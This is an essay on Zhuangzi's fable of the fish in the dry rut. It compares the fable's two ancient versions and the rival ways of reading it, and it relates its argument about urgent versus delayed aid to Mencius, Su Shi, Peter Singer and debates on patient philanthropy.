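# Zhuangzi's fish in the dry rut: urgent aid and promised future aid

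## The story, its two ancient versions and what it is taken to mean

The fish in the dry rut is a short fable from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese philosophical book written mostly in the 4th to 2nd centuries BCE. A poor man asks a lord for grain, and the lord promises him gold later. The man answers with a tale about a fish stranded in a wheel rut. The fish needs a little water but is told of a plan to divert a river. It replies that by the time the river comes, it will be found at the dried-fish stall. Chinese speakers still use "a fish in a dry rut" for someone in desperate need, and the fable raises the question of how much a large benefit is worth if it comes too late to save the person who needed it.

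The book takes its name from Zhuang Zhou, a thinker about whom almost nothing is certain. His traditional dates, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi (Chuang-Tzu, 369—298 B.C.E.)*, put him in the later 4th century BCE. The book collects parables, jokes and arguments, many of them between animals or imaginary people, and later readers made it one of the two founding texts of Daoism, the philosophy of the dao or "way". The surviving version comes from Guo Xiang, a scholar who died in 312 CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi*, Guo cut a disorganized collection of 52 chapters to 33 and sorted them into Inner, Outer and Miscellaneous Chapters. He traced only the seven Inner Chapters to Zhuang Zhou's lifetime. Chapter 26 is one of the Miscellaneous Chapters. Scholars have mostly accepted Guo's judgment, and Kwek (2019), in *Critique of Imperial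 Reason*, notes that many regard everything outside the Inner Chapters as later addition. The sinologist A. C. Graham credited much of the Miscellaneous material to "syncretists", late eclectics who tried to combine every school's view into one. None of this is firm, and even the Inner Chapters may not be Zhuang Zhou's, but it suggests that someone else wrote the story in which he goes out to borrow grain, whether or not he ever did so.

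### The version in the Zhuangzi

Zhuang Zhou's family is poor, so he goes to the Marquis of Jianhe to borrow some grain. The marquis says yes. He says he will soon have the money from his fief and will then lend Zhuang Zhou three hundred in gold, and he asks whether that will do.

Zhuang Zhou flushes with anger and tells the marquis what happened to him on the road the day before. He heard a voice and saw a fish in a carriage rut. The fish said it was a Wave Official of the Eastern Sea and asked him for a dipper of water to keep it alive. Zhuang Zhou agreed, saying he was about to go south to visit the kings of Wu and Yue and would turn the West River and send it to the fish. The fish flushed with anger too. It said that it had lost its element and had nowhere to go, that a dipper of water would keep it alive, and that if this was his answer, he had better look for it soon at the dried-fish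 stall.

The episode stops there, and the marquis never replies.

In the story he tells the marquis, Zhuang Zhou takes the marquis's part, promising the fish river water as the marquis promised him gold. The two exchanges match very closely in the Chinese, which the Chinese Text Project's *外物* ("External Things") prints beside James Legge's Victorian translation. Both promises open with the same word of assent and close with the same two-word question, and the same four characters describe Zhuang Zhou's anger and the fish's.

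The river scheme is also less certain than the loan. The marquis only has to wait for his revenue, whereas Zhuang Zhou has to travel to two distant courts, and presumably win over their kings, before anyone can move the water. Wu no longer had a king by then, because Yue had conquered it in 473 BCE, about a century before Zhuang Zhou's traditional date of birth. Perhaps the writer wanted an impossible errand, or perhaps Wu and Yue were just the names that came to mind for the far south-east.

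Translators disagree about the fish. Legge calls it a goby, Burton Watson, in the *Complete Works of Chuang Tzu* (Chuang Tzu is the older spelling of Zhuangzi), calls it a perch, and Herbert Giles, in his 1889 translation, calls it a stickleback. The Chinese word, *fu*, usually means the crucian carp, a small, common freshwater fish. The species doesn't affect the argument, but the lord's title may. Watson takes Jianhe as a place, while Legge translates the characters as "Marquis Superintendent of the He", an overseer of the river. If Legge is right, the joke is more pointed, because Zhuang Zhou is describing an absurd piece of river engineering to the official who oversees the river.

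The fish asks for "a dou or a sheng" of water, two ordinary measures of volume. A bronze standard measure that the state of Qin issued in 344 BCE holds one sheng, about 0.2 litres, and ten sheng made a dou, so the fish is asking for between a cupful and two litres. Legge's "a gallon or a pint" keeps the homely sound but more than doubles the amounts. Watson's "dipperful" works because *dou* was also the word for a ladle. This much water would keep the fish alive in the rut for a while, which is all it asks for, but even two litres would not give it anywhere to live.

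### The version in the Shuoyuan

A second version survives in the *Shuoyuan*, a collection of anecdotes that the Han court scholar Liu Xiang compiled in the 1st century BCE. Project Gutenberg published the relevant part of the Chinese text in 2005 as *說苑, Volume 9-12*. The two versions share an outline but differ in almost every detail.

In the second version, the lord is Marquis Wen of Wei. Instead of offering gold, he tells Zhuang Zhou to wait until the grain comes in from his fief, when he will give him some. The fish lies in an ox's hoofprint by the road. It sighs and asks whether it can still live, but never asks for a dipper of water. Zhuang Zhou tells it to wait while he goes south to see the king of Chu about breaching the Yangzi and the Huai. The fish answers that it has only a basinful around it, and that if he goes to see the king, he will find it at the dried-fish stall.

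Then Zhuang Zhou explains himself, which he does not do in the *Zhuangzi*. He tells the marquis that he has come to borrow grain because he is poor, and that if he must wait for the fief's grain, the marquis can look for him in the market where labourers hire themselves out. The marquis then sends a hundred zhong of grain to his house. At the usual 640 sheng to the zhong, that is nearly 13,000 litres. Li Kui, a minister of the historical Marquis Wen, estimated how much a family of five eats in a year, and by his figures the gift would last such a family about seven years.

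In the *Zhuangzi*, the lord's offer differs from the request in three ways: it is money rather than food, it is far larger, and it comes later. A reader cannot tell from the frame story alone which of these has made Zhuang Zhou so angry. In the *Shuoyuan*, the marquis offers the food requested and names no amount, so the only remaining difference is the delay. The consequence of waiting is also less severe for Zhuang Zhou. The fish will die, but he expects to become a hired labourer, which would be a disaster for an educated man but still short of starvation.

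The happy ending suits the chapter in which Liu Xiang placed the anecdote. The chapter is about skilful persuasion, so a fable in it needs to get a result, and a hundred zhong is a generous one. It opens with advice from the Confucian philosopher Xunzi on how to win a ruler over, including the use of comparisons. In the same chapter Huizi, Zhuang Zhou's friend and debating partner in the *Zhuangzi*, defends comparisons to a king who has told him to speak plainly without them. Huizi asks the king to imagine a man who has never seen a pellet bow. The man learns nothing if he is told that a pellet bow is like a pellet bow, but he understands if he is told that it is like a bow with a bamboo string. Huizi concludes that a persuader has to start from what the listener knows.

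The scene cannot be historical. Marquis Wen died in 396 BCE on the usual modern dating, or in 387 on an older one, and Zhuang Zhou was traditionally born in 369. The marquis probably appears because he was known for taking correction well. Elsewhere in the same chapter he fails to empty his cup at a drinking party, accepts the penalty from the man he had put in charge of the rules, and makes that man his guest of honour. The *Shuoyuan* is therefore good evidence for how one learned reader, within two or three centuries of the *Zhuangzi*, expected people to understand the fable, but it is no evidence for what Zhuang Zhou did.

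### Help that comes too late

On the plainest reading, the story is a rebuke of late help, and Zhuang Zhou himself uses it that way in front of Marquis Wen. The wording in the *Zhuangzi* supports this reading. The fish says that a dipper of water now would keep it alive, but that by the time the river arrived it would already be on sale. The river's size makes no difference, because no amount of water can help the fish after it dies. Guo Xiang's comment on the passage is similar, though it concerns what is fitting more than what is prompt.

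Zhuang Zhou's anger looks excessive if the marquis has only misjudged the timing. A man who asks for grain and is promised a large loan later might be disappointed, or might explain that he cannot wait, but Zhuang Zhou is furious before he has explained anything.

### A refusal in polite form

The anger is easier to understand if the marquis has no intention of lending. On this reading his promise is a disguised refusal, and Zhuang Zhou exposes it by repeating the formula in the fable with a promise nobody could believe. Much in the *Zhuangzi* version fits. The marquis agrees at once but gives no date, and he offers far more than his visitor came for, which costs him nothing while the money is still to come. Zhuang Zhou would also have little reason to mimic the phrasing so exactly if he objected only to the delay. The fish objects to the answer itself as much as to the wait, and in Watson's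 translation it protests at being given "an answer like that".

The marquis's promise is not absurd in itself, however. Fiefs did produce revenue, and a lord might well be short of cash until it came in. The *Zhuangzi* does not give his motives. In Liu Xiang's *Shuoyuan*, Marquis Wen tells Zhuang Zhou to wait for the grain from his fief, but sends him a hundred zhong a few lines later. He must have had the grain already or been able to get it quickly, so he did not need to wait for the harvest. That need not make him a liar. He may simply not have thought about what waiting would mean for Zhuang Zhou, and he changes course as soon as he sees it. The marquis in the *Zhuangzi* gets no chance to show whether he would do the same, so the suspicion that he was politely refusing fits that version much better than the *Shuoyuan*.

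### A lesson for the borrower

Both of these accounts put the lord in the wrong, but the story can also be read as questioning the borrower's reliance on him. Chapter 26 opens with the statement, in Watson's translation, that "external things cannot be counted on", and then lists people who found this out, including loyal ministers whose rulers killed them and devoted sons whose parents did not love them. After a short passage on how worry over profit and loss burns people up inside, Zhuang Zhou goes to the marquis to borrow grain. In that position the story looks like one more example, since the marquis's grain and his goodwill are both external things.

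Kwek describes the book's likely audience as *shi*, educated men of modest rank who lost standing as the old noble houses declined and came to depend on posts in a ruler's administration. Such men would have known what it was like to wait for a lord to keep his word, so they may have felt the story sharply. The fish is also a kind of official, far from the sea where it held its post.

More support comes from another group of stranded fish, in chapter 6, one of the Inner Chapters. When the springs dry up, the fish lie together on the ground and wet each other with their spit, but they would do better to forget each other in rivers and lakes. The next sentence draws a parallel with morality: people would do better to forget both the sage-king Yao and the tyrant Jie than to praise one and condemn the other. Perkins (2010), in *Of Fish and Men*, a study of the fish in some thirty passages of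 the *Zhuangzi*, reads the spitting as an image of moral effort in a disordered age. At best, such effort is what creatures do once they have lost the conditions in which they could live without thinking about one another. Perkins also links a fish as big as a boat, which is at the mercy of ants once on land, to people who come to harm by entering political life.

Chapters 6 and 26 share a line about Yao and Jie as well as the image of stranded fish. In chapter 26 the line appears in Lao Laizi's rebuke of Confucius, three episodes after the fish in the rut. Whoever assembled that chapter very likely knew the passage in chapter 6 or drew on the same stock of sayings. When the two passages are read together, the dipper of water seems something like the spit in chapter 6, because it saves a life but a fish that needs it is already in trouble.

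It is less clear how far this weakens the case for the dipper. The passage in chapter 6 ranks swimming in a lake without help above lying on dry ground with it, and nobody would choose the dry ground. It gives no advice for a fish already on the ground, which still needs water. Zhuang Zhou promises the fish in the rut a river, which is better by the standard of chapter 6, but the fish would not live to reach it.

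The weakness of this reading is that it depends on the order of the episodes, and nobody can be sure how old that order is. Dirk Meyer, in *Truth claim with no claim to truth* (2015), holds that much of the material is probably from the Warring States period (the centuries before the unification of China in 221 BCE), but that the chapters owe their present form to Guo Xiang's editing. The opening statement about external things also appears almost word for word in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium of about 239 BCE, with other stories to illustrate it and without the fish. Giles reports that the 17th-century commentator Lin Xizhong condemned the rut episode on grounds of style. If the episode is a late insertion, its place after the opening lines could be an accident. However, scholars have become more willing to look for design in these chapters. Wim De Reu's "A Ragbag of Odds and Ends?"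 (2015) examines the composition of chapter 26, and Meyer, who finds that the separate stories of chapter 17 work together as a whole, likens De Reu's analysis to his own.

If the lesson is that a wise man does not count on external things, Zhuang Zhou, who flushes with anger, needs it more than anyone else in the story. A writer of the *Zhuangzi* might well have enjoyed that irony. In the next chapter of Watson's *Chuang Tzu*, Confucius's disciple Zengzi looks back on his two official posts. He was happy in the first, though it paid only three fu of grain, less than a third of one zhong, because his parents were alive and he could feed them. By the time he earned three thousand zhong in the second, they were dead, and he was sad. Up to this point the story resembles that of the fish, since the large sum comes too late. But then another disciple asks whether Zengzi can at least claim to be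 free of entanglement. Confucius says no, because a man who was really free would have watched three fu or three thousand zhong go by like sparrows or mosquitoes.

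## The case for small help in time

### The fish's argument

The fish's answer to Zhuang Zhou contains a short argument:

1. Without water the fish will soon die. The moment of its death is the deadline.
2. A dipper of water before the deadline will keep it alive.
3. The water from the river scheme will reach the rut after the deadline.
4. Water is no use to a dead fish.

The river scheme would not save the fish, and neither would a bigger one, because the water would still arrive too late. Let T be the latest time at which water can still save the fish, and m the least water that will keep it alive. Help of size s that arrives at time t saves the fish if s is at least m and t is no later than T.

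Under this rule, help must be sufficient as well as timely. A single drop of water would not save the fish even if it came at once. A river already running beside the rut would be far better than a dipper of water, since the fish could swim away in it. The fish's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer small gifts to large ones. The dipper of water is better than the promised river because it is enough to keep the fish alive and is available now.

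The fish states the second premise outright. In Legge's translation on the Chinese Text Project, it tells Zhuang Zhou that with a gallon or a pint "I should keep alive". Its remark about the dried-fish stall implies the first and third. Neither of them says how long the fish has left or how long the river will take, but nobody would expect Zhuang Zhou to visit two southern courts and redirect the river before the water in the rut dries up.

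The argument fits Zhuang Zhou's own case less well. He is strong enough to walk to a lord's house and get angry there, so he may well survive until the taxes come in. If the money is due next week and his family can buy food on credit until then, the third premise is false for him, and three hundred in gold is a much better offer than a bag of grain.

A Japanese retelling in *Uji shūi monogatari*, a collection of tales from the early 13th century, removes this doubt. Zhuang Zhou has run out of food that day and asks a neighbour for enough millet to eat. The neighbour tells him to come back in five days, when he expects to have a thousand pieces of gold, and adds that he would be ashamed to give so distinguished a man only a day's millet. Neither Chinese version gives the lord this motive, but it is believable, because a small gift can look stingy and a giver may put it off until he can afford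 a generous one. In the Japanese version, the man who meets the fish also gives it water, which he never does in the Chinese.

### What fits is never too small

Guo Xiang, who edited the *Zhuangzi*, wrote a commentary on it in about 300 CE. In his note on the fish, he writes that nothing that accords with principle is small, and that size is no use in a thing that does not accord with it. "Principle" here is *li*, the pattern that things properly follow. Guo's test is whether the help fits the need, and lateness is only one way to fail it. Gold would not help in a famine if nobody had grain to sell. The whole West River would probably not help the fish even if it came at once, since it would wash the fish away.

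Cheng Xuanying, a Daoist priest who wrote a subcommentary on Guo's notes in the 7th century, puts more weight on timing. He writes that everything, large or small, has its right moment, and that help that misses the moment is useless however large. Buddhists used his phrase for meeting the moment to describe teaching suited to its hearers, so the phrase keeps some of Guo's idea of fit.

Guo's note may partly reflect his own philosophy. Chen Yun (2019), studying "small and great" in the first chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, treats him as the main representative of the view that the two are equal. In that chapter, a cicada and a small dove laugh at a giant bird that climbs ninety thousand li into the sky. Later commentators such as Lu Xixing and Xuan Ying took the giant bird's side. Guo held that each thing has its own limit and does well by keeping to it. He read this view even into a passage about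 limitlessness, and the commentator Lin Zi criticized him for it. Itoh Ryo (2023), studying Guo's ideas about the rule of sages, likewise finds places where Guo deliberately changes the text's meaning and others where he rejects it.

Guo hardly needed to change anything in the fish story. The same first chapter has an everyday example of fit. A traveller to the nearby fields needs three meals, while one who is going a thousand li must spend three months gathering provisions. Those provisions would be no help on the short trip. Guo had more in common with the marquis than with the fish, at least by the end of his life. According to Itoh, he turned down appointments when he was young but later held great power on the staff of the Prince of Donghai.

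### Distant water and a nearby fire

A similar argument appears in "The Forest of Persuasions", a chapter of anecdotes in the *Han Feizi*, a book of political thought from the 3rd century BCE. Duke Mu, the ruler of the small state of Lu, has sent some of his sons to serve as officials in Jin and others in Chu. An adviser, Li Chu, objects that the people of Yue are good swimmers, but if you send to Yue for someone to save a drowning child, the child will die. The sea has more than enough water to put out a fire, but fetching it would take too long. "Distant water cannot put out a nearby fire," he says. Jin and Chu are strong, but Qi is next door to Lu, and he fears that the two distant states will not come when there is trouble.

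Li Chu is talking about allies, and nobody in his examples offers a small gift in place of a large one. The swimmers are skilled enough and the sea holds enough water, but both are too far away to help in time. Lu is also better off than the fish, because its trouble has not started yet. The duke still has time to look for help nearby or come to terms with Qi, whereas the fish can only ask whoever happens to be passing.

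Li Chu's warning proved only partly right. Sima Qian's historical tables record that Qi attacked Lu in 394 BCE, during Duke Mu's reign, and took a town. Han, one of the three states that were replacing Jin, sent help but did not save the town. Chu, one of the two distant friends, conquered Lu in the middle of the third century BCE. A persuader arguing the other side could have pointed out that a strong friend too far away to help might later be close enough to invade.

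### Petitioners in the rut

The Chinese idioms "a fish in a dry rut" and "the dried-fish stall" both come from the fable. The stall is where a person in need will end up if help does not come. In a Ming dynasty (1368–1644) primer for children, Cheng Dengji wrote that a carp in a dry rut can hardly wait for the West River.

Educated men often applied the image to their careers, where the deadline is much less clear. In 675 the poet Wang Bo wrote a preface for a banquet at the Pavilion of Prince Teng, praising the man who can lie in a dry rut and still be cheerful. In the next line he says that a whirlwind can reach the northern sea, though it is far away, and that the morning has gone but the evening is not too late. This is almost the opposite of what the fish says. Wang was about 25 and out of office, and he could reasonably hope for another post if he waited, so for him the first premise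 was false, or seemed to be. According to the usual account, he died the following year after falling into the sea.

Li Bai used the fish to ask for help. The court had banished him for joining a prince's failed bid for power, then pardoned him on his way into exile. In about 760 he gave a poem to an official named Shi at a banquet in Jiangxia, in modern Wuhan. "In a dry rut I think of flowing water," he writes, and he ends by hoping for wings and to be transformed like the great fish of the northern ocean, which becomes a giant bird. This is much more than the dipper of water the fish asked for. A request that begins with an emergency can easily grow, so the person being asked has some reason for caution.

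Han Yu, later the most admired prose writer of the Tang dynasty, made a more careful case in a letter to an influential man in 793. He was then a candidate in an official examination, which he went on to fail three times. He describes a strange water creature that can fly up to heaven when it has water but now lies helpless a few feet away from it. A strong man could put it back by moving a hand or a foot. Han Yu does not mention the rut, but he adds a point that the fish leaves unsaid, which is that helping would take the strong man almost no effort. His creature is also prouder than the fish and would sooner rot in the mud than wag its tail for pity.

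In 1090 Su Shi, a poet who was then governor of Hangzhou, petitioned the court for measures against a coming famine. He argued that relief given before people are starving takes far less and reaches far more people than relief given afterwards. He compared two cases from the same region. In the famine of the mid-1070s, officials did not report the shortage in time. The court eventually sent 1.23 million shi of rice, roughly 80 million litres, and officials handed it out from door to door, but by Su's figures more than 500,000 people died. In the winter before he wrote, the court acted early. It cut the grain that the region owed in tribute and sold rice from the public granaries. Prices fell, and Su reported that nobody starved.

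Su does not mention the fable, but the rice of the 1070s came too late, much like the river water promised to the fish. His comparison of the two shortages is imperfect, because he wanted the court to act and had good reason to sharpen the contrast, and the shortages may not have been equally bad at the start. His early measures were also large, with the cut in tribute alone coming to about half a million shi. Still, they show why the minimum aid needed can depend on when it arrives. The fish needs the same dipper of water today or tomorrow, but a famine gets more expensive to stop as families sell what they own, merchants hold back grain and disease spreads. Acting early can therefore reduce the amount of help needed, which is a stronger claim than any the fish makes.

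### The child in the pond

The best-known modern argument of this kind is Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, when about nine million refugees from East Bengal were in India and short of food, shelter and medicine. He argues that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer does not mention the fish or Li Chu's drowning child.

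The fish shows only that the dipper of water is worth more to it than the river. Singer's principle explains why a passer-by would be wrong to refuse the dipper, because two litres of water matter much less than a life. Nobody can prevent a death that has already happened, so the principle also implies a deadline, though Singer does not spell it out.

Singer also argues that distance makes no moral difference. Li Chu's view is compatible with this, because he objects to distance only when it causes delay. He would accept help from the swimmers of Yue if they could reach the child in time. Singer accepts that distance once made it harder to help, but thinks that fast transport and relief workers on the spot have largely removed the difficulty.

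Some of Singer's critics said that famine relief only postpones starvation, because a growing population will run out of food again. Singer agrees that population cannot grow for ever. Instead of replying that saving lives now must come first, he says that anyone who accepts the objection should give to organisations that work on population control. He thinks the objection changes where the money should go but does not justify keeping it. His argument therefore supports the fish less than his pond example suggests, because his principle would favour a river over a dipper of water whenever the river prevented more deaths. Earlier in the essay, he describes a similar conflict in India. Without more foreign aid, the country would have to let the refugees starve or take money from its own development programme, which would mean more Indians starving later.

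### After the dipper

The objection about postponement also applies to the fish, and it is the best objection to the fish's argument. A dipper of water leaves the fish in the rut, where the sun will dry up the new water within a few days and the fish will need another dipper. If the fish is going to die there anyway, the gift has done very little for it.

The usual reply is that later help can save the fish only if it is still alive. Zhuang Zhou could provide both the dipper of water and the river, since he could pour out some water before he sets off for the south. That water would keep the fish alive until the river arrives, whereas the fish would die if it had to wait for the river alone. Similarly, the marquis in the *Shuoyuan* sends grain at once and can still send more after the harvest.

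But one dipper of water may not last until the river comes. If a two-litre dipper keeps the fish alive for two days and the river takes ninety days to arrive, the fish needs forty-five dippers, or ninety litres. That is still very little water, but someone has to stay by the road and pour it, and Zhuang Zhou will be away at court. The reply is therefore strongest when the wait is short or somebody is free to keep helping. It is weakest when nobody is going to bring the river, because the fish would then need dippers of water indefinitely.

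Nobody in the *Zhuangzi* suggests carrying the fish to a river. This would take longer than filling a dipper but far less time than digging a canal, and it would get the fish out of the rut for good. In the Japanese retelling, the man offers to take the fish to open water, but only in two or three days, when he will be going that way himself. The fish says it cannot wait even that long and asks him to wet its throat today.

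Later in chapter 26, Zhuang Zhou makes a point to his friend Huizi that bears on how much help is enough. The earth is vast, he says, but a man standing on it uses only the ground under his feet. He asks whether that ground would still be useful to the man if someone dug away everything around it, down to the underworld, and Huizi admits that it would not. Zhuang Zhou is defending useless things here and isn't discussing the fish, but a dipper of water is rather like the ground under the man's feet. It is all the fish can use now, but it helps much more if the fish then has somewhere to go.

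## The case for large and slow schemes

### Prince Ren's great fish

The story right after the fish in the rut praises a man who is not interested in small fish. Prince Ren makes a giant hook and a thick black line, baits the hook with fifty bullocks and sits down on Mount Kuaiji to fish in the Eastern Sea. He casts every morning for a year and catches nothing. Then a huge fish takes the bait and thrashes until the waves rise like mountains and the noise frightens people a thousand li away. The prince cuts the fish up and dries it, and everyone east of the Zhe River and north of Cangwu, a mountain in the far south, eats their fill.

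The narrator then laughs at people who carry a rod to the ditches and watch for small fry, since they will hardly land a big fish there. In the Chinese text on the Chinese Text Project, one of the two small fish he names is the *fu*, the same kind of fish that lay in the rut. The reader has just felt sorry for one *fu*, and the narrator now treats *fu* as not worth a great man's trouble.

The two stories share other details. The fish in the rut held its post in the Eastern Sea, where the great fish is caught. Mount Kuaiji, in the second story, was in Yue, where Zhuang Zhou said he was going. The great fish also ends up dried, as the fish in the rut expected to. Whoever put the stories side by side may have enjoyed these parallels, though a writer who wanted a sea monster in the far south-east would have needed the Eastern Sea anyway.

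The story's one good point in defence of large schemes is that a project can look like a complete failure for a long time and still achieve more than any number of days spent fishing in a ditch. After eleven months, Prince Ren had lost his bullocks and caught nothing.

But nobody in the story is hungry while he waits. Fifty bullocks are several tonnes of beef, and in a famine his neighbours would have objected to using them as bait. The fish's answer to the river scheme applies here too, because anyone who had starved during that year would not have lived to eat the catch.

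The narrator's subject is ambition and breadth of mind, not food. His moral is that people who parade little theories to "fish for the post of district magistrate" (in Watson's *Chuang Tzu*) are far from great understanding, and that a man who has never heard of Prince Ren's style is not fit to help run the world. This is a little awkward for Zhuang Zhou, who has just told a lord a small tale in the hope of getting some grain.

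In his note on the passage, Guo Xiang writes that people's aims differ, and so small and great each have their proper use in managing the world. This agrees with his note on the fish in the rut, but it is much more even-handed than the story, in which the prince plainly comes off better.

### Lao Laizi's rebuke

Two episodes later, the recluse Lao Laizi scolds Confucius in words that sound like an argument for the long view. In Watson's translation, Confucius cannot bear to watch the sufferings of one age, and so he makes trouble for ten thousand ages to come. In Legge's, he is instead "stubbornly regardless of the evils of a myriad ages". The translators disagree over one verb, *ao*, which usually has to do with arrogance or disdain. Pity for the present causes later harm in Watson's reading, while in Legge's it leaves no room for concern about later harm. Legge's reading is closer to what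 a modern defender of large, slow schemes would say.

On either translation, Lao Laizi's advice does not support the river scheme. He tells Confucius to stop praising good kings and condemning bad ones, and says that the sage is reluctant to begin anything. The disciple who first spotted Confucius thought he looked like a man trying to attend to everything within the four seas. That description fits someone who plans to visit two kings and divert a river far better than it fits someone with a dipper of water.

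The end of chapter 26 gives an example of the kind of harm Lao Laizi may have in mind. A man at the Yan Gate received an official post for starving and disfiguring himself in mourning for his parents. The other villagers copied him, and more than half of them died. Rewarding a devoted son must have looked harmless, even admirable. It is much harder to imagine similar harm from giving two litres of water to a fish in a wheel rut.

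The fish could object that the people of those ten thousand ages are not the ones suffering now. This objection is weaker against Lao Laizi than it was against Prince Ren. Lao Laizi, at least in Watson's translation, complains about harm to later people, and harming strangers is no more acceptable if they are not yet born.

### Bridges, mugwort and a drowning world

The *Mencius*, the collected conversations of a Confucian philosopher who lived around the same time as Zhuang Zhou, contains better arguments for slow schemes. Three short passages are relevant, though none mentions the fish.

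Zichan, chief minister of the small state of Zheng in the 6th century BCE, used his own carriage to take people across the Zhen and Wei rivers. Mencius calls him kind but ignorant of how to govern (4B2). He says that if the government finishes the footbridges in the eleventh month and the carriage bridges in the twelfth, nobody will have to wade. These months fell in about October and November, before the water was at its coldest. Mencius adds that a minister who tries to please people one at a time will not have enough time.

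The argument is partly that a bridge takes everyone across, every day, for years, while a carriage takes a few people when the minister happens to be there. It is also that giving lifts takes time from governing, which only the minister can do, when anyone with a cart could carry people across.

The fish's objection that help will come too late applies only weakly to building a bridge. People who wade a cold river get across, and most of those who wade it this winter will be able to use the bridge next winter, so the later beneficiaries are largely the same people. The objection would be stronger if travellers were drowning. A minister can also order a bridge and still give someone a lift on his way home, so Mencius's complaint holds only if the lifts replace the bridge.

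It was probably unfair to the real Zichan. According to the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle mostly of the 4th century BCE, he reorganised Zheng's fields and irrigation ditches. After one year the people sang that they would join anyone who tried to kill him. After three years they sang that he had made their fields productive, and asked who could succeed him if he died. This is a better example of a slow scheme than Prince Ren's fish, because the same people who put up with the first year benefited by the third.

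Liu Xiang included a similar story in the *Shuoyuan*, which also has the second version of the fish in the rut. Jing Cha, another minister of Zheng, meets a man whose legs are freezing from wading a river in winter. He takes the man into his carriage and covers him with his robe. A statesman from Jin criticizes this, saying that under a good official the bridges would be ready and even the cattle would keep their feet dry. Liu evidently saw no need to choose between giving urgent aid and planning ahead.

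Mencius also compares the rulers of his day to a man who has been ill for seven years and needs mugwort that has been dried for three years (4A9). Doctors burned dried mugwort on or near the skin, and old leaves were supposed to work best. Mencius says that if the man never starts storing any, he will never have it. The rulers want to win the whole realm, but they have not begun the slow work of governing humanely.

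The example of the sick man who needs mugwort dried for three years is a good reply to anyone who rejects a remedy merely because it is slow. If he had put leaves aside when he first fell ill, they would have been ready four years ago. But on any given day three years seems too long to wait, so he never begins. The remedy is for him and not for some later patient, so the fish could object only that it would come too late. A man who has been ill for seven years and has several more ahead should start drying mugwort today, but a man who will die this week needs something else.

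In the third passage (4A17), Mencius argues with Chunyu Kun, a clever talker at the court of Qi. Chunyu Kun asks whether propriety forbids men and women to touch when they hand things to each other, and Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun then asks whether a man may give his hand to a drowning sister-in-law. Mencius replies that anyone who would not is a wolf, and that such cases call for *quan*, weighing circumstances against a rule. Chunyu Kun says the whole world is drowning and asks why Mencius does not rescue it. Mencius answers that one rescues a drowning sister-in-law with the hand and a drowning world with the Way, and asks whether Chunyu Kun expects him to save the world by hand.

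Mencius was explaining why he would not bend his principles to take office, as Chunyu Kun wanted. His answer assumes that a problem on the scale of the whole world needs good government, which individual rescues cannot replace, however many there are. He plainly thinks that even a man busy with the Way must save his sister-in-law from drowning. Elsewhere (1A3) he condemns rulers who keep their granaries shut while people starve on the roads and then blame the harvest.

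Mencius leaves out the people who drown before the Way arrives. A drowning world is made up of drowning people, and each of them has as little time as the sister-in-law. He could fairly say that he has only two hands and cannot save them all, but the Way is still no use to those who have already drowned.

### Giving later

In a modern version of the argument, someone who wants to do as much good as possible can give money away today, or invest it and give away a larger sum later. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing by 5% a year, which becomes about $125,000 in a hundred years (more precisely, a little over $131,000) and $17 million in two hundred.

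In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that people tend to find this conclusion surprising, including the philosophers Dan Moller and Laura Valentini. He points out that people are quite happy for altruists to delay in other contexts, but he does not conclude that everyone should wait. In a *Summary* of the paper, Riley Harris describes it as a simple framework that donors can use to decide for themselves.

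In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, the economist Philip Trammell (2018) argues that if a giver expects to learn nothing about where to give, the financial case for waiting depends roughly on whether money grows faster than the cost of doing good. (RPTP is the "rate of pure time preference", the extent to which people care less about a benefit merely because it comes later.) The cost of doing good can rise because the cheapest opportunities go first. Once a country has stamped out a disease that was cheap to prevent, saving the next life there costs more.

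A long-lived fund also loses money along the way, through theft, bad management, confiscation, or trustees who spend it on something else. Let r be the yearly return, h the share lost or diverted each year, and g the yearly growth in the cost of a given benefit. Waiting t years then multiplies the good that the money does by

[(1 + r)(1 − h) / (1 + g)]^t

With r = 5% and g = 2%, money held for fifty years without losses does about 4.3 times as much good as it would today. If the fund loses 1% a year, it does about 2.6 times as much. If it loses 4% a year, it does only about 0.55 times as much, so waiting loses nearly half the good. Waiting and giving today do equal good when the annual loss rate, h, is just under 2.9%. The difference between losing 1% and 4% might escape notice in any single year, but over fifty years it determines whether waiting does much more good than giving today or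 much less.

The kind of loss h stands for also matters. A fund might lose 4% of its money every year, or face a 4% chance every year of losing everything. The average result is the same, but in the second case the fund has only a 13% chance of lasting fifty years. If it lasts, it does 4.3 times as much good, and if it doesn't, it does none.

The historical record could help settle the size of h, but people read it differently. The online exchange *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* is about the many charitable funds that have collapsed, including waqfs (Islamic endowments). One participant argues that a new waqf could have a real chance of lasting a thousand years even if a billion others had failed. The question in the title is one of Trammell's replies to the pessimists, and it's a fair one, since a fund meant to be spent down has not failed when its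 money runs out. Still, anyone choosing a value for h today would be unwise to ignore how many funds have collapsed.

Trammell thinks the interest rate is not the main consideration for donors like him. In his 2018 post, he argues that we have no good way to forecast the long-run effects of what we do, and that the chance to learn more should outweigh everything else. This is a good reason to wait when the giver is unsure what would help, but the fish has told Zhuang Zhou what would help it.

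Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, points out that a patient donor's timing also affects what less patient donors do. Suppose two people fund the same public good and one of them cares more about the near future. If the patient one spends now, the impatient one can give less, so some of the patient donor's money only replaces the other's. In the simplest cases that Trammell (2021) models in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the patient funder therefore spends nothing early on and the impatient funder spends nothing later. This is a sensible division of labour when one person can bring the fish dippers of water while the other saves up for the river, but it fails the fish if only a patient person is on the road that day.

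The formula counts benefits but ignores who receives them. A fund that could save 100 people today could instead save about 258 in fifty years at a 1% loss rate, but none of the original 100 would be among them. For any one person with a deadline, g does not stay at 2%. Su Shi's famines became more expensive to relieve with every month of delay, and no amount of money can save the fish after it dies.

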